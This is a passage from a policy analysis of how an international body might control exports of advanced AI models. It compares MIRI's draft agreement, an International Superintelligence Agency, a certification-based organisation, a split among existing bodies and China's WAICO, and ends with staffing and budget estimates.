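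The most serious objection follows from Wolf's own reasoning. He argues that controls by the United States alone eventually become counterproductive because they encourage companies to develop the technology elsewhere, so he wants all the producing countries to act together. Nearly all the countries that produce advanced chipmaking equipment are American allies, and the parallel controls have so far concentrated on hardware of this kind. The EU's September 2026 update, for example, added equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times. But China is one of the main producers of AI models, and a group without it would leave out the leading supplier of open-weight ones.

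A smaller group would still be useful for closed models that are well ahead of anything available for download. It could agree on security standards for their weights, consult before anyone exported them and list a dangerous new ability within days. It could also deal with spyware if it included the countries that make it. A group formed only from Wassenaar's Western members would leave out Israel, a leading supplier. Membership should depend on what a country produces and how well it enforces controls, and the group should stay open to states that meet the standard later.

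### Three designs for a treaty agency

Most proposals for an AI treaty agency have a broader aim than controlling exports. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted an agreement meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They start from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

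The proposed agreement would create two bodies. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, check how their owners used them and keep the technical definitions current. Its Director-General, appointed for four years, could change a computing threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could veto it.

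According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a member would have five days to answer an inquiry about its compliance. Fundamental changes would require an amendment supported by every member of the Executive Council, and the parties would review the whole agreement every three years. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

Reducing the number of vetoes from 42 to two would make decisions much faster when the two countries agreed, but if they disagreed, nothing could replace an expired emergency measure. The other parties would be subject to limits they had no vote on, although the Council could invite some of them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who leads in AI.

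A companion draft treaty shares the power more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and an Executive Council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms. The Director-General would have the same 30-day emergency power. The Council could extend a change by consensus or, if it did not reach consensus within 24 hours, by a majority of those present and voting.

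Under these rules, the permanent members would have no veto. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could extend a limit on American and Chinese companies even if both governments objected. This would protect the agency from deadlock, but it would also give the two countries it most needs a strong reason to stay out.

Export control would be a secondary tool for either agency, applied mainly to chips and the equipment for making them. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American entry on model weights. If the ban worked, nobody would train new models covered by that entry, and only existing ones would be left to export. A government that only wants to keep dangerous software from certain buyers doesn't need such a sweeping agreement, and most governments would not sign one for that purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge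 that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

A 2023 proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors is closer to what an export body needs. Their International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or individual models, for meeting common standards of AI oversight. Certified states could refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised hardware to those states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar organisation, which would monitor governments as the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls do, and would help countries that fell short of the standards.

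| Design | Who decides | What happens to an emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China, each with a veto | Lapses after 30 days unless both approve it |
| International Superintelligence Agency | A council of 15, mostly by majority | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves it |
| International AI Organization | An organisation that certifies states | Depends on the rules its members adopt |

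Aviation shows how certification can put pressure on a government. In early 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai carriers from adding flights. Thailand checked its airlines again under stricter rules, and the organization lifted its public warning about Thailand in October 2017.

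An export body could offer similar rewards and penalties. Companies in certified countries could buy most listed software under a general licence, while those in other countries would have to apply for each purchase. Governments would then have a reason to improve their controls, even without thousands of banks watching, as there are for money laundering. Sales of phone-hacking tools would still need individual review, even among certified states, because a country can guard its exports well but have a police force that spies on journalists.

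Negotiators would also have to decide which models the rules covered. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Proposals for how often to review a threshold to keep it current range from at least once a year to every couple of months. The treaty should therefore say who may change the threshold, how quickly and by how much, rather than fix the number.

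Even a treaty with wide support takes years to negotiate and bring into force. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in July 1957. States began negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in the early 1980s and signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force more than four years after that. In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. If a software agency began work in 2031, the models it was designed for might already be obsolete.

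### Dividing the jobs among existing bodies

Governments could avoid founding a new agency by giving each job to a body that already does something similar. Wassenaar and the Australia Group would keep their lists. National AI safety institutes would test models. Scholefield and colleagues report such institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague could administer disputes when both governments agreed, and the Security Council could deal with the worst breaches.

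Using the institutes makes sense under any of the options, because they employ people who know how to test a model and most licensing offices don't. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a network of institutes the authority to pause dangerous development. But the institutes are cautious about what their tests can prove, and Britain's has said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. A test can more easily show that a model has a listed ability, which is what officials need to know to apply an export control.

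Dividing the work would leave nobody responsible for the whole of it. Suppose the British institute found that a model could both disable industrial controllers and help design a pathogen. It would tell the British licensing office, which would have to send separate proposals to Wassenaar and the Australia Group, and each group would discuss the model on its own timetable. The institute might be unable to share its full results with Wassenaar, because Russia would see them. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling the model from a country that had not heard about the problem. At the least, the governments would need a small office to carry each case from one body to the next.

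China has founded a new organisation that might seem suited to some of this work. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more soon joined, and by November a ministry spokesperson counted 38 founding members.

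The organisation was still being set up at that point. China's legislature decided on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to the text in Beijing Daily. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported three days later that the spokesperson had said China was the first country to ratify it and would press ahead with getting the organisation running.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO as having a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists common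 technical standards and support for open-source development.

These are mostly ways of spreading AI, and neither account mentions restricting exports. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could in theory create a working group on dangerous transfers. But the United States and the EU countries are not members. Of the 37 countries that SESEC lists, only Russia and South Africa also belong to Wassenaar. The list includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries that the American chip rule of November 2026 singled out for licences. Governments that resent such rules may find China's offer more attractive.

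Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees WAICO as part of a rivalry between China and the United States over who sets the norms for AI. If WAICO develops its own standards for testing models, its members could find it hard to apply an entry based on a Western test. Wassenaar's Secretariat should therefore try to arrange regular technical talks with WAICO, as it already does with dozens of countries outside the group. The two bodies might agree on how to measure a dangerous ability even if they disagreed about who should have the software.

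### What each option would cost

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €80 million. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million, over a third of which pays for nuclear verification. Both spend roughly €160,000 per employee. At that rate, Wassenaar's Secretariat, with about a dozen people, would cost around €2 million a year.

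A software body would fall between Wassenaar and the chemical weapons organisation. The estimate below uses the same 200-day working year and the same numbers of exceptions and company audits as before. The other figures are new assumptions.

| Job | Yearly work | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Revising the list, including emergencies | A permanent technical team | 10 |
| Ruling on coverage | 100 rulings, 15 staff days each | 8 |
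| Deciding exceptions | 1,000 requests | 23 |
| Reviewing governments | 42 members every four years, 150 staff days each | 8 |
| Auditing companies | 59 audits, 40 staff days each | 12 |
| Settling disputes | A small permanent team | 5 |
| All jobs | | 66 |

With one manager or support worker for every three specialists, the body would have 88 staff and cost about €14 million a year, excluding computing power for testing models. An extended Wassenaar that only revised the list, gave rulings and reviewed governments would need 35 people and about €5.6 million a year. A smaller group would spend less on reviews but have fewer members to share the cost.

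Inspecting data centres would cost more. If teams of five visited 100 sites four times a year and spent ten working days on each visit, the body would need another 100 inspectors and 33 support staff. Its budget would rise to about €35 million, still less than half that of the chemical weapons organisation. Stationing inspectors permanently at each site, as the MIRI draft may require, would cost several times as much.

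None of these sums is large for governments that want to control software worth billions. Finding the staff would be harder than raising the money, since people who can test an advanced AI model can earn far more than €160,000 at the companies they would be checking. If the body depended on one or two large contributors, they could slow an unwelcome investigation by paying late. The members should give it a reserve of at least six months' spending, or about €7 million for the body without data-centre inspectors.
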